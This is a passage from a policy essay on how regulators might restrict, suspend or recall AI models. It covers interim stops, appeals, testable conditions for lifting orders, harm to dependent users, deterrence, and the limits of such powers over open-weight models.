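An interim stop should expire after perhaps seven days unless the regulator publishes reasons for extending it. Unlike a certificate's expiry date, this deadline would put the burden of proof on the government. Extensions should be possible because a week may be too short to test a biological risk properly.

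The company should be able to appeal immediately, but the restriction should normally stay in force in the meantime. Otherwise the company could keep a dangerous model online just by appealing. The Kill Switch Act follows this rule, but it is too generous to the government when the department fails to respond by the five-day deadline. It would be better to send the case straight to a judge at that point. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, so national security would not justify giving the company no explanation.

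#### Conditions for return

An order restricting or suspending a model should come with a list of what the developer must do to have it lifted. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT over its use of personal data. About two weeks later, it published a list of required changes, most of them due by the end of April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Anthropic had no such public list in June 2026 and negotiated its return privately.

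When a regulator restricts or suspends a model over a safety flaw, the main condition for lifting the order should be a test that the regulator or a certifying body can repeat. The order might require a new filter to block 99% of a fresh set of attacks similar to those that exposed the flaw, while refusing no more than a stated share of ordinary requests. Other promises, such as help with government research, should go in separate agreements that the company can decline without losing its product.

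#### People who depend on the model

Suspending a model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The June order cut off customers in Europe, and the European Commission warned that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The order also took Mythos 5 from organisations using it to defend their networks, and barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best placed to fix the problem.

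Burnside advises businesses to list which of their tasks depend on a single model and to make sure they can switch to another. This is sensible, but a small clinic may not have the staff to do it. Developers could reduce the damage when a model is withdrawn by keeping an earlier certified version ready and testing the switch before an emergency. A regulator could also give hospitals and emergency services a short grace period, unless their use of the model is the danger.

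#### Whether a drastic power deters

A recall may deter developers less than a milder measure that regulators use more often. If a recall would cost a developer €5 billion but the regulator would order one after only 1% of serious breaches, the expected loss per breach is €50 million. If a restriction would cost €300 million and the regulator would order one after half of such breaches, the expected loss is €150 million. The Commission therefore needs to be willing to use the milder measures in Article 93, even if the threat of a recall gets more attention.

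The June order made drastic action by the US government much more believable. However, a penalty deters unsafe conduct only if companies know what conduct will trigger it. Without published standards, a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty mainly by pleasing the administration. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that the threat had an effect, but not that it made the model safer.

### Open-weight models

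None of these powers works well after a developer has published a model's parameters. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Download sites and large cloud companies are obvious candidates. If cloud companies handle 80% of a model's use and all obey an order to stop running it, that use will stop. But the remaining 20% will probably include the people the order was meant to stop, since criminals have good reason to keep private copies.

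American law may also make early action harder. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which seems to fit downloadable models better than hosted ones. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating downloadable models. Courts might also treat publishing a model's weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether they will, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme in case they do.

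The most useful time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its parameters are published. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for, say, 90 days, while outside testers attack it and the developer watches for misuse. If either found a serious danger, the developer could still switch the model off. The delay would inconvenience researchers who need the parameters, and some dangers would appear only after the hosted period.
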